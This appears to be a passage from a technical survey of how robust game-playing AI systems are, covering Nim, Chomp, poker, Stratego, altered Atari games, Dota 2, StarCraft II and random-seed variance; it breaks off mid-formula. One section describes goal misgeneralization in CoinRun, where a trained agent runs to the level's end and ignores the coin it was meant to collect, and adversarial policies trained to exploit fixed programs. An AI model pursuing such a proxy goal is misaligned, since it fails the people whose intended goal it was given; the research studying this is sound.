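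A second network also received the previous position, and its accuracy eventually passed 99.9%. In every training example, the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so the network needed only the old and new sizes of the heap that had just changed. For example, suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the opponent reduces the heap of 7 to 4. In binary, 111 and 100 differ in the last two digits, so the new nim-sum is 011, or 3. Removing the heap of 3 returns the nim-sum to zero.

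The shortcut relies on the player having moved correctly on the previous turn, so it doesn't work for an arbitrary position. When Riis started games from random positions and let the networks play without search, the versions that saw two positions won 59.6% of games against those that saw one. With 200 simulations per move, they won 79.5%. Both results include versions from early in training.

These networks learned from a teacher's correct answers, so their success doesn't show that self-play could have produced the same skill. Riis also describes training by playing against a nearly perfect teacher, but notes that learning from wins and losses alone is difficult even then.

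Riis also proves that a certain class of shallow networks with limited numerical precision can't compute parity for inputs of every length. The theorem doesn't rule out success on seven heaps, because it concerns boards of unlimited size. He cautions that this kind of theory doesn't determine what networks can learn in practice.

A larger network can still misjudge a small parity problem. Zhou and Riis gave Leela a chess position that imitates a version of Nim with heaps of three and two. The policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value network scored the winning move correctly, and the search switched to it after examining three positions. Search could make up for what the policy network hadn't learned because there were so few moves to calculate.

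### Exact answers in Connect Four and Chomp

Connect Four and Chomp also have computable answers, so they can be used to check whether the problem extends beyond Nim. Kong, Ram and Yu (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, listed at ICML 2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on both, using standard image-recognition-style networks and, for Chomp, 800 simulations per move.

Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. Like Nim, Chomp is an *impartial game*, meaning that both players have the same moves available from any position.

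Every position in such a game has a *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that isn't the number of any position reachable in one move. If the moves lead to positions numbered 0, 1 and 3, the number is 2. The player to move is losing if the number is zero, so a winning move leads to a position numbered zero. In Nim, a position's Grundy number is its nim-sum, but no simple formula is known for Chomp. Kong and colleagues computed the numbers recursively.

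The program played perfectly in the sample games shown on square boards. The first player can win on these boards with a simple strategy, which is to remove everything except the top row and left column and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The 9×10 and 10×11 boards lack this symmetry, and the program's first move was wrong in every test game on them.

Kong and colleagues then added a third term to the training objective:

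−Σ q(a) · log p(a),

where p(a) is the policy network's probability for move a, and q(a) divides nearly all the probability equally among the moves that an exact solver recommends. They left the search and the value labels unchanged. For each version, they ran 60 games of self-play, using three separately trained networks, and also tested positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without an error | Best moves in random positions |
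|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | with exact answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | with exact answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | with exact answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so the test counts a move as an error if it still wins but takes longer. The percentages therefore understate how often the program preserved the correct result. But some errors were serious. In one sample game, the program trained by self-play opened outside the three central columns and turned a winning position into a losing one.

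The exact answers helped much more in Chomp. The conference abstract by Kong and colleagues reports perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four, but the detailed figures don't support either claim.

The improvement in Chomp suggests that the training signal was a larger obstacle than network size, because the same network played far better when it also learned from correct moves. But the two boards have only about 92,000 and 353,000 positions, so the network may have memorised many answers. Training was also short, with ten rounds of 700 games for Chomp and 20 for Connect Four. Kong and colleagues didn't test whether longer training or more search would have helped.

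Giving the Chomp network the last three positions instead of one didn't help. Its accuracy in full games was 48.3% on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board. A Chomp move can shorten many rows at once, so comparing two boards doesn't reveal the reply as easily as it does in Nim.

To check for wrong labels, Kong and colleagues counted how often a player won from a position that was lost with perfect play. In Connect Four, this happened in 14.4% of such positions with ordinary self-play and 17.4% with the exact answers. On the 9×10 Chomp board, the rate rose from 3.1% to 14.0%, even though the program chose far more correct moves. Self-play produces wrong labels, but their number doesn't by itself explain how well a program plays. The count also leaves out winning positions that the player went on to lose.

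On the 10×11 board, the program trained with exact answers made no errors in 60 games from the starting position, but it chose a losing move in six of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it had little practice with such positions because perfect play may never reach them.

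## Poker and Stratego: soundness when information is hidden

In the board games covered so far, both players see the whole position, so a search can start there and ignore lines of play that can no longer occur. Poker players hide their cards, and Stratego players hide the identities of their pieces. In these games, a search that ignores those other lines can produce a strategy that loses heavily to an opponent who knows the strategy.

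### A coin game that can't be solved in parts

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate the problem with a two-player coin game. The coin's owner flips it and sees the result, but the guesser doesn't. The owner can then sell the coin or play. By selling, the owner gains $0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 on average if it landed tails. If the owner plays, the guesser calls heads or tails. The owner loses $1 if the call is correct and wins $1 if it is wrong. The guesser's payoff is always the opposite of the owner's.

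If the guesser always calls heads, the owner can sell after heads for $0.50 and play after tails for $1, an average of $0.75. If the guesser always calls tails, the owner can average $0.25. The guesser's best strategy is to call heads 25% of the time. The owner then earns $0.50 after heads and loses $0.50 after tails, whether they play or sell, and so averages zero.

Now suppose the two sale prices are swapped. The guesser's calls and their payoffs haven't changed, but the guesser's best strategy is now to call heads 75% of the time. A search that covers only what can happen after the owner decides to play can't distinguish the two games.

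One possible fix is to estimate how likely heads is once the owner has decided to play. Suppose the guesser has a rough strategy for both players, which Brown and Sandholm call a *blueprint*. In this blueprint, the owner plays 75% of the time after heads and 50% after tails, so if the owner plays, the probability of heads is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%. If the search treats that figure as fixed, it will always call heads. The owner can then sell after every heads and play after every tails, for an average of $0.75. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe subgame solving*, because it relies on the opponent continuing to follow the blueprint.

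### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), a method from 2007, avoids this problem by solving the game as a whole. Two copies of the algorithm play each other repeatedly and track *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by choosing a different action.

Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the algorithm chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regrets, so it plays paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds.

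In poker, CFR keeps separate regrets for each decision point. A decision point covers all the situations that look the same to the player, so a player with two kings faces the same one whatever cards the opponent holds. CFR weights each regret by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead to that point if the player tries to reach it.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies CFR uses during training approaches optimal play. The guaranteed limit on this average strategy's exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. The limit holds against every opponent, including ones unlike the copies used in self-play. AlphaZero's training has no comparable guarantee. However, CFR's guarantee covers only the game it solved. It also concerns average winnings, so a sound strategy can still lose individual games.

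### Cepheus and "essentially solved"

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced a nearly optimal strategy for it in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Their program Cepheus plays this strategy. They ran a faster variant of CFR for 1,579 rounds on 200 computers, which took 68.5 days.

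The researchers used the players' latest strategies instead of the averages because the latest strategies had approached optimal play in earlier experiments. CFR's usual guarantee covers only the averages, so they calculated the best response to the latest strategies and found an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per game. An mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each game.

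Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play couldn't reliably distinguish this strategy from a perfect one. They imagined an opponent who always makes the best response and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million games. The result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold at 95% confidence is

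1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game,

or 1.05 mbb. By the end, this opponent would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but the standard deviation from luck would be about 39,000. The claim is therefore weaker than the checkers proof, which leaves no remaining error.

The calculation also shows that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per game. The solution covers play from the start of the game, and Bowling and colleagues note that a strong solution isn't well defined for poker. As in the coin game, a later position has no single value of its own.

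### Local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips they have, which raises the number of decision points above 10¹⁶⁰. For years, the leading programs used CFR to solve an *abstraction*, a much smaller version of the game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet an amount outside the abstraction, the program treated it as a similar amount within it. The guarantee applied only to the abstraction, and nobody could compute a program's exact exploitability in the full game.

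*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a method for calculating a lower limit, called *local best response*. It plays against a program and looks up how likely the program is to take each action with every possible hand. Suppose a strong hand and a weak hand are equally likely, and the program bets 80% of the time with the strong one and 20% with the weak one. If it bets, the probability that it has the strong hand rises to 80%.

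Local best response updates the probabilities of all possible hands in this way. It then chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again afterwards. The value of calling, for example, is

w · pot − (1 − w) · cost of calling,

where w is the probability of winning. With 300 chips in the pot, a cost of 100 and a 20% chance of winning, calling is worth 60 − 80 = −20 chips, so folding is better. Local best response only makes legal plays, so it can't win more on average than a true best response would.

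| Program | Loss to local best response (mbb per game) |
|---|---|
| Always folding | 750 |
| Act1, third in the 2016 competition | 3,302 |
| Slumbot, second in the 2016 competition | 4,020 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 version | 4,789 |

All three competition programs lost more than four times as much to local best response as they would have by folding every hand. This weakness was hard to see in their competition results, because fewer than 24 mbb per game separated the top three programs in their 2016 matches. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition but lost more than Act1 did to local best response. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to save disk space.

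They also tested a program that distinguished all possible hands but had learned only a few bet sizes. When local best response used only those sizes, it lost at least 424 mbb per game. That loss doesn't show that the program was sound, because a full best response using the same sizes would have won 90 mbb per game. When local best response could choose from 56 actions, including many unfamiliar bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb per game. Unfamiliar bet sizes were a damaging distribution shift for this program, even though the cards and rules were the same.

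### Safe search in DeepStack and Libratus

A search during play can respond to the exact bet an opponent has made, but it must avoid the mistake in the coin game. In the blueprint for that game, the guesser calls heads half the time, calls tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits $1 the rest of the time. Against this strategy, the owner averages $0 by playing when the coin lands heads and $0.50 by playing when it lands tails.

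A safe search lets the imagined owner either face the guesser's new strategy or take these old amounts. Always calling heads no longer looks good, because the owner would take the $0 after heads and play for $1 after tails. Calling heads between 50% and 75% of the time, and never forfeiting, keeps the owner's results after both heads and tails at or below the old amounts, so the new strategy can't be more exploitable than the blueprint.

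| How the guesser chooses | Calls heads | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, forfeits 25% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe search | 100% | $0.75 |
| Safe search that improves both results equally | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Safe search that also considers the sale price | 50% | $0.25 |
| Best strategy for the whole game | 25% | $0 |

The fourth strategy accounts for the $0.50 sale that an owner gives up by playing after heads. The guesser can therefore allow the owner a higher payoff after heads and defend more against tails. This assumes that the sale price is fixed. If selling led to another part of the game, searching that part could change the price, so Brown and Sandholm use a cautious estimate of it.

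DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) does a safe search at every decision. It tracks how likely it would be to hold each hand after its actions so far, and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. It then runs CFR on the next part of the game. Early in the game, it stops the search at the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate how much each hand is worth from there. Those values depend on what both players are likely to hold, so the network takes these probabilities as input.

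The safety theorem says that the exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is a limit on the network's error, T is the number of rounds of CFR, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. The theorem requires every value that the network returns to be within ε of a correct one. Moravčík and colleagues measured average errors on new situations, which don't establish such a limit. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually plays, because its search considers only a few bet sizes.

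Moravčík and colleagues made unfamiliar situations less of a problem by training their network on millions of randomly generated poker situations, including combinations of likely hands that good players would rarely produce. A network trained only on self-play would have had less practice with these.

DeepStack won by an average of 492 mbb per game against 33 professional players over 44,852 games. Local best response lost to it by at least 350 mbb per game in every main setting tested. This is a large improvement on the earlier programs. But local best response also lost to the program with few bet sizes when limited to bets that program knew, so DeepStack could still have weaknesses that the method can't find.

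Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program, plays a precomputed blueprint strategy early in a hand. It starts searching in the third betting round and searches again after every later bet by the opponent. In January 2017, it beat four specialists by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm prove that safe search can't make a strategy more exploitable than its blueprint if it uses suitable limits on what the opponent could earn elsewhere. In practice, they often replace these limits with estimates, which gives up the guarantee but usually works better.

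They measured the effect in a simplified poker game small enough for exact calculations. The blueprints sorted the possible hands into 2,000 or 30,000 groups after the first three public cards.

| Method | Exploitability with 2,000 groups (mbb) | With 30,000 groups (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe search | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe search | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Search with estimates | 38.5 | 9.8 |

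Unsafe search worked well with the coarser blueprint but made the finer one almost ten times as exploitable. A developer could easily have missed that failure without calculating exploitability exactly.

In another experiment, one player could bet three-quarters of the pot, a size missing from the opponent's abstraction (its simplified version of the game). When the opponent treated this as a bet size it already knew, it was exploitable by 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Solving the situation again with the actual bet reduced this to 119 mbb. These figures come from smaller games, and the evidence for Libratus in full no-limit hold'em is its match result.

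### Why the guarantee lapses with six players

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It also combines a blueprint with search, but the safety theorems for DeepStack and Libratus cover only two-player zero-sum games.

The theorems rely on a property of *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, your opponent can gain only what you lose, so if you play an equilibrium strategy, the opponent cannot reduce your average result below the value of the game.

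In a three-player game, a player using an equilibrium strategy can lose money on average if the other two change their strategies. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails. If one choice differs from the other two, that player pays $1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. Choosing at random with equal probabilities is an equilibrium strategy for all three players, and each then averages zero. But if two players switch to always choosing heads, the third differs from them half the time and loses $1 a round on average.

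A player can lose even if the other two aren't cheating. Always choosing heads is also an equilibrium if all three do it, and so is always choosing tails. If two players always choose heads and the third always chooses tails, the third loses $2 every round.

CFR can still reduce each player's regret in a game like this, but low regret doesn't ensure that the average strategies form an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium wouldn't protect a player if several opponents changed their strategies at once. The evidence for Pluribus therefore comes from its results against people.

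### Ataraxos: search with too many hidden possibilities

Stratego is a two-player game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board, and they then take turns moving one piece. When a piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move. A hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands, so DeepStack can store a value for each one, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces.

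*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that works with samples of these arrangements. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves, and both learn by self-play. Simple self-play can cycle when information is hidden, with each new strategy beating the last without improving overall. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalised strategies that became too predictable, then gradually relaxed the penalty and made smaller updates. If they relaxed it too quickly, the program often became easy to exploit.

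A third network learned from the finished self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible arrangements of those pieces. It tries its candidate moves in these arrangements and plays each line up to 40 moves ahead, with the move network choosing for both sides. It then averages the estimated results, uses the averages to adjust the move network's probabilities, and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

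A simplified version of the adjustment is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(value / c),

where c controls how closely the search must follow the move network. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the search estimates their values at 0.10 and 0.12. With c = 0.02, the second move's probability rises to 64%. As c approaches zero, the search puts all its probability on whichever move has the higher estimate, however small the difference.

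| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Normal search | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 2148 |
| Search without the restriction to stay close to the move network | 1733 |

Without the restriction, the program was much weaker with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had adapted to peculiarities of its own move network that other opponents don't share. In the chess tests of Leela, by contrast, even a short search corrected most of the network's mistakes.

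Normal search still assumes that the opponent has arranged and moved the pieces as Ataraxos would. Unsafe subgame solving makes a similar assumption, and a human opponent may well violate it. Sokota and colleagues' training of the prediction network was meant to help it handle unfamiliar play. The restriction in the search also limits how far a wrong prediction can change the program's moves, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on exploitability as DeepStack's theorem does.

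The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The series is better evidence of soundness than a few casual games would be, because Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and received a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego world championship.

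Sokota and colleagues also tested a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with five draws, although he had already played 50 games against a similar strategy.

The main text and methods give match results and Elo ratings but no exploitability figure. An earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, shows how much match results can depend on the opponents. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website against opponents who didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

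Sokota and colleagues wanted to play Ataraxos against DeepNash, but DeepMind told them that its code no longer worked. Sokota and colleagues have published their own code and the records of the Niemeijer games. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, so other researchers could realistically repeat it.

### Training an approximate best response

Researchers can also look for a program's weaknesses by training an adversarial policy against it. This policy learns through reinforcement learning which actions lead to better results. Because the tested program doesn't change, the policy can treat that program's behaviour as part of the game.

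Like local best response, this gives only a lower bound on exploitability. But the learner doesn't need to see the tested program's action probabilities or assume that betting will stop, so it can plan a trap over many moves.

Training an opponent against a fixed copy of Ataraxos would be a useful test, because the opponent could play millions of games to look for a weakness. Niemeijer had only 20 games to find one, while Ataraxos needed about 163 million games of self-play to learn Stratego.

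## Atari, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: changed screens, changed opponents and repeated training

Most programs that learn video games are not given rules they could use to search ahead. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions, receives rewards such as points, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Researchers call the trained program an *agent*. In games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, an agent usually receives the last four images of the screen and chooses a joystick action, so a change in the game's appearance can affect how the agent plays.

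### Breakout with the paddle moved

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the standard layout with A3C, a leading method at the time, and tested them on altered layouts without further training.

The researchers compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick. The Schema Network plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. This is a kind of search that uses learned rules instead of hand-written ones.

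| Layout | A3C | A3C with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The ball and paddle behaved the same way in every layout, so the Schema Network could plan for a new layout with the rules it already had. Unlike ordinary A3C, it also received a list of the objects on the screen. But A3C still did poorly when given similar information, so the object data alone don't explain the difference.

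The table doesn't show how far A3C's scores fell, because Kansky and colleagues don't give its score on the standard layout. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies used, so it may not have been very good at Breakout even on that layout.

### Atari games made simpler

Fully trained agents can fail after small changes too. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so they made the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran. Many variations remove a danger or only change a colour.

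Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a larger collection to test six kinds of agent that learn from the screen. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. The researchers also recruited people online, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. The table gives scores before and after the change for the people and for two of the training methods, PPO and IMPALA.

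| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still in line | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
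| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The Boxing agents fell from almost perfect scores to the level of random play because of one colour. In Pong, the cause is less obvious. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use that paddle's position to work out where the ball is. Earlier research had found that agents rely on this shortcut. It wasn't apparent from maps of the parts of the screen that influenced their choices, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

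The altered Pong isn't harder to learn. New PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on it from scratch scored 18.1, compared with 16.0 for agents trained and tested on the original.

IMPALA handled the changes better than the other methods, and its average stayed above expert human level across all the variations. In Asterix, its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 when the character Obelix replaced Asterix. But it lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method made it more robust. However, its network also differed from those of most other agents, and they didn't test the two explanations separately.

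Some other agents received the positions of objects instead of the full image. One received only masks marking those positions, and it scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. Its score in Kangaroo still fell from 8,425 to 0 without enemies, so removing irrelevant details from the input helped when the game's appearance changed but not when its gameplay changed.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games in code that researchers can edit directly. They tested PPO agents on a wider range of changes in 15 games and found similar drops.

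### What the comparison with people can show

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach a young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but can also score points by punching monkeys. Agents learn to punch monkeys, and they scored zero on the variation that removes them. This doesn't necessarily mean that they forgot how to play, because PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the variation itself for 10 million frames also scored zero. Those agents had probably never reached the young kangaroo by trial and error, so they had no reward to learn from, but people read a description of the game's objective before they played.

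Blüml and colleagues measure adaptation by the relative change in score, after subtracting what random play achieves:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the scores of the player and of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the variation. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over random play therefore falls from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. The people's lead rises from 5.4 to 8.4, a change of +55%, although they gained only three points and still lost most of their rallies. In the altered game, they finished only about three points ahead of PPO.

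The human players were beginners with little skill to lose, and they always played the variation last, after more practice. Some may have known what to expect, since a sample information page for Freeway told players that all the cars would be stopped. The final data cover 128 people, only eight or nine per game. These problems make the size of the human advantage uncertain, but they don't explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

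### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

An agent that fails in the altered Pong can no longer return the ball reliably. This differs from *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the goal during training.

The standard example is CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent became good at reaching that end. When researchers moved the coin to a random place, it still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

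The training rewards did not favor looking for the coin over running to the end of the level. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in a fraction p of the training levels, and an agent that runs to the end always misses it in those levels. That agent collects 1 − p coins per level on average, while an agent that looks for the coin collects one. If p is zero, both get the same reward, so training can produce either.

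The agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place, which fits this explanation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. That agent could find coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

Other kinds of variety didn't have this effect. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the wrong goal despite training on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right. The levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the agent needed variation in the coin's position. A developer who doesn't suspect that two features always occur together may generate many thousands of levels without separating them.

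As a remedy, *CoinRun* also proposes letting the agent keep learning on the altered levels without rewards. It reports that this agent pursued the coin, but the method requires examples of the new situation before the agent has to act in it.

### Opponents in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play it, mostly through self-play, using thousands of graphics processors over several months. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, losing about 40.

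Thousands of games against strangers test a system on a much wider range of opponents than a match against one team. But a system with a high win rate can still have a serious weakness, as can one with a high Elo rating. If the system had an independent 0.6% chance of losing each game, a team would beat it three times in a row about once in 4.6 million three-game attempts. Repeated wins by one team would therefore suggest unusual skill or a strategy that the system couldn't handle. If only a few teams found such a strategy, the overall win rate would barely change.

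StarCraft II, a game of building and commanding armies, is thought to have many cycles of strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack may beat investment in the economy, heavy defences may beat the early attack, and investment in the economy may beat heavy defences in the long run. An agent trained by simple self-play can therefore forget how to beat earlier strategies.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's top public rank, Grandmaster, in 2019, trained in a *league* to counter this. The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents, and the main agents continued to play against them. They met difficult opponents more often, with probabilities proportional to

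(1 − w)^k,

where w is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and k controls how strongly training favours hard opponents. With k = 2, an agent that beats three old versions 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If it began to forget how to beat the first one, that opponent would appear more often.

The league also contained *exploiters*. Some trained only to beat the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that worked against the whole league. They were like adversarial policies, except that the main agents could learn from losing to them.

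League training can correct only the weaknesses that league members find, so an outside opponent could still discover a strategy that none of the exploiters had tried.

### How a random seed changes the result

Reinforcement learning can also give different results even when the game, code and settings are the same. Training begins with random network weights and includes random actions, and a number called the *seed* determines both. An agent learns from the situations its own actions lead to, so a small early difference can change all of its later training data.

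In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues tested how much the random seed affects results. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes their most surprising result. They trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

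*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports the same problem with two popular methods, especially in a simulated running task. It also notes that some published code searched for the best seed.

A short calculation shows why five runs can mislead. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two groups of n runs has a standard deviation of

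σ · √(2/n).

If scores from individual runs have a standard deviation (σ) of 100 points, the difference between the averages of two five-run groups has a standard deviation of 63 points, even when both groups use the same algorithm. With 50 runs in each group, it falls to 20 points. Selecting the best runs also biases the result upward. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16σ above the true mean, and the average of the best two is about 0.83σ above it. Kansky and colleagues therefore favoured A3C when they reported only its best two runs out of five.

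In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues measured how much scores on 26 Atari games varied when training was repeated. They compared five algorithms that learned each game from two to three hours of play. Scores were scaled so that random play counted as 0 and human play as 1, and researchers usually reported the median across games. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, about 36% of SPR's average improvement over a competing algorithm. They concluded that reliable medians would need 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups could run.

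Many researchers now follow advice to report the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 100, the ordinary mean is 16 and the interquartile mean is 4.5. They also recalculate it many times from random samples of their runs to show how uncertain it is. A handful of runs may still miss an unusually bad outcome.

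Studies still use few training runs. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) reports ten per game, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports five, and Delfosse and colleagues generally used three in their JAXtari experiments. Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle, however. JAXtari can train an agent from screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, so 50 runs of one game would take about two days.

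### Repeatable agents from variable training

A trained agent can play identically every time, even if repeating its training would produce a different agent. Its network no longer changes, so its games will not vary if it always chooses its highest-rated action and the game has no randomness. The original Atari games have none, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. To prevent this, Blüml and colleagues started each test game with up to 30 idle steps and gave every action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one.

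Developers can also make training repeatable. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines the individual sources of randomness in training. If a developer controls all of them, the same seed will produce the same network, but a different seed may still produce a much weaker one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and advises researchers to run several.

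*Let's Play Again* (2019) points out that researchers also need to measure how much the scores of a single trained agent vary from game to game. For n training runs with m test games each, the standard deviation of the overall average is

√(σ_train²/n + σ_play²/(nm)),

where σ_train measures how much agents from different runs differ in average score, and σ_play measures how much one agent's scores vary between games. Suppose both are 100 points. Three agents that play ten games each give an average with a standard deviation of 61 points. If they play 1,000 games each, it falls only to 58. Thirty agents that play a single game each bring it down to 26, with no more test games than in the first case.

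Someone who plans to use one particular agent should test that agent in many games, because other training runs don't affect how it plays. But retraining it with a new seed produces a different agent, so the old test results may no longer apply.

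## Language models and search in games they have not seen

An Atari agent trains on one game for millions of frames before being tested. In *general game playing*, a program receives the rules only when the game starts and has to play without training on that game. Search can begin immediately because it needs only the rules.

### Playing from the rules alone

The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network. To score a new position, the program plays out the rest of the game with random moves, often several times, and averages the results. On its path through the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

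Q + c · √(ln N / n),
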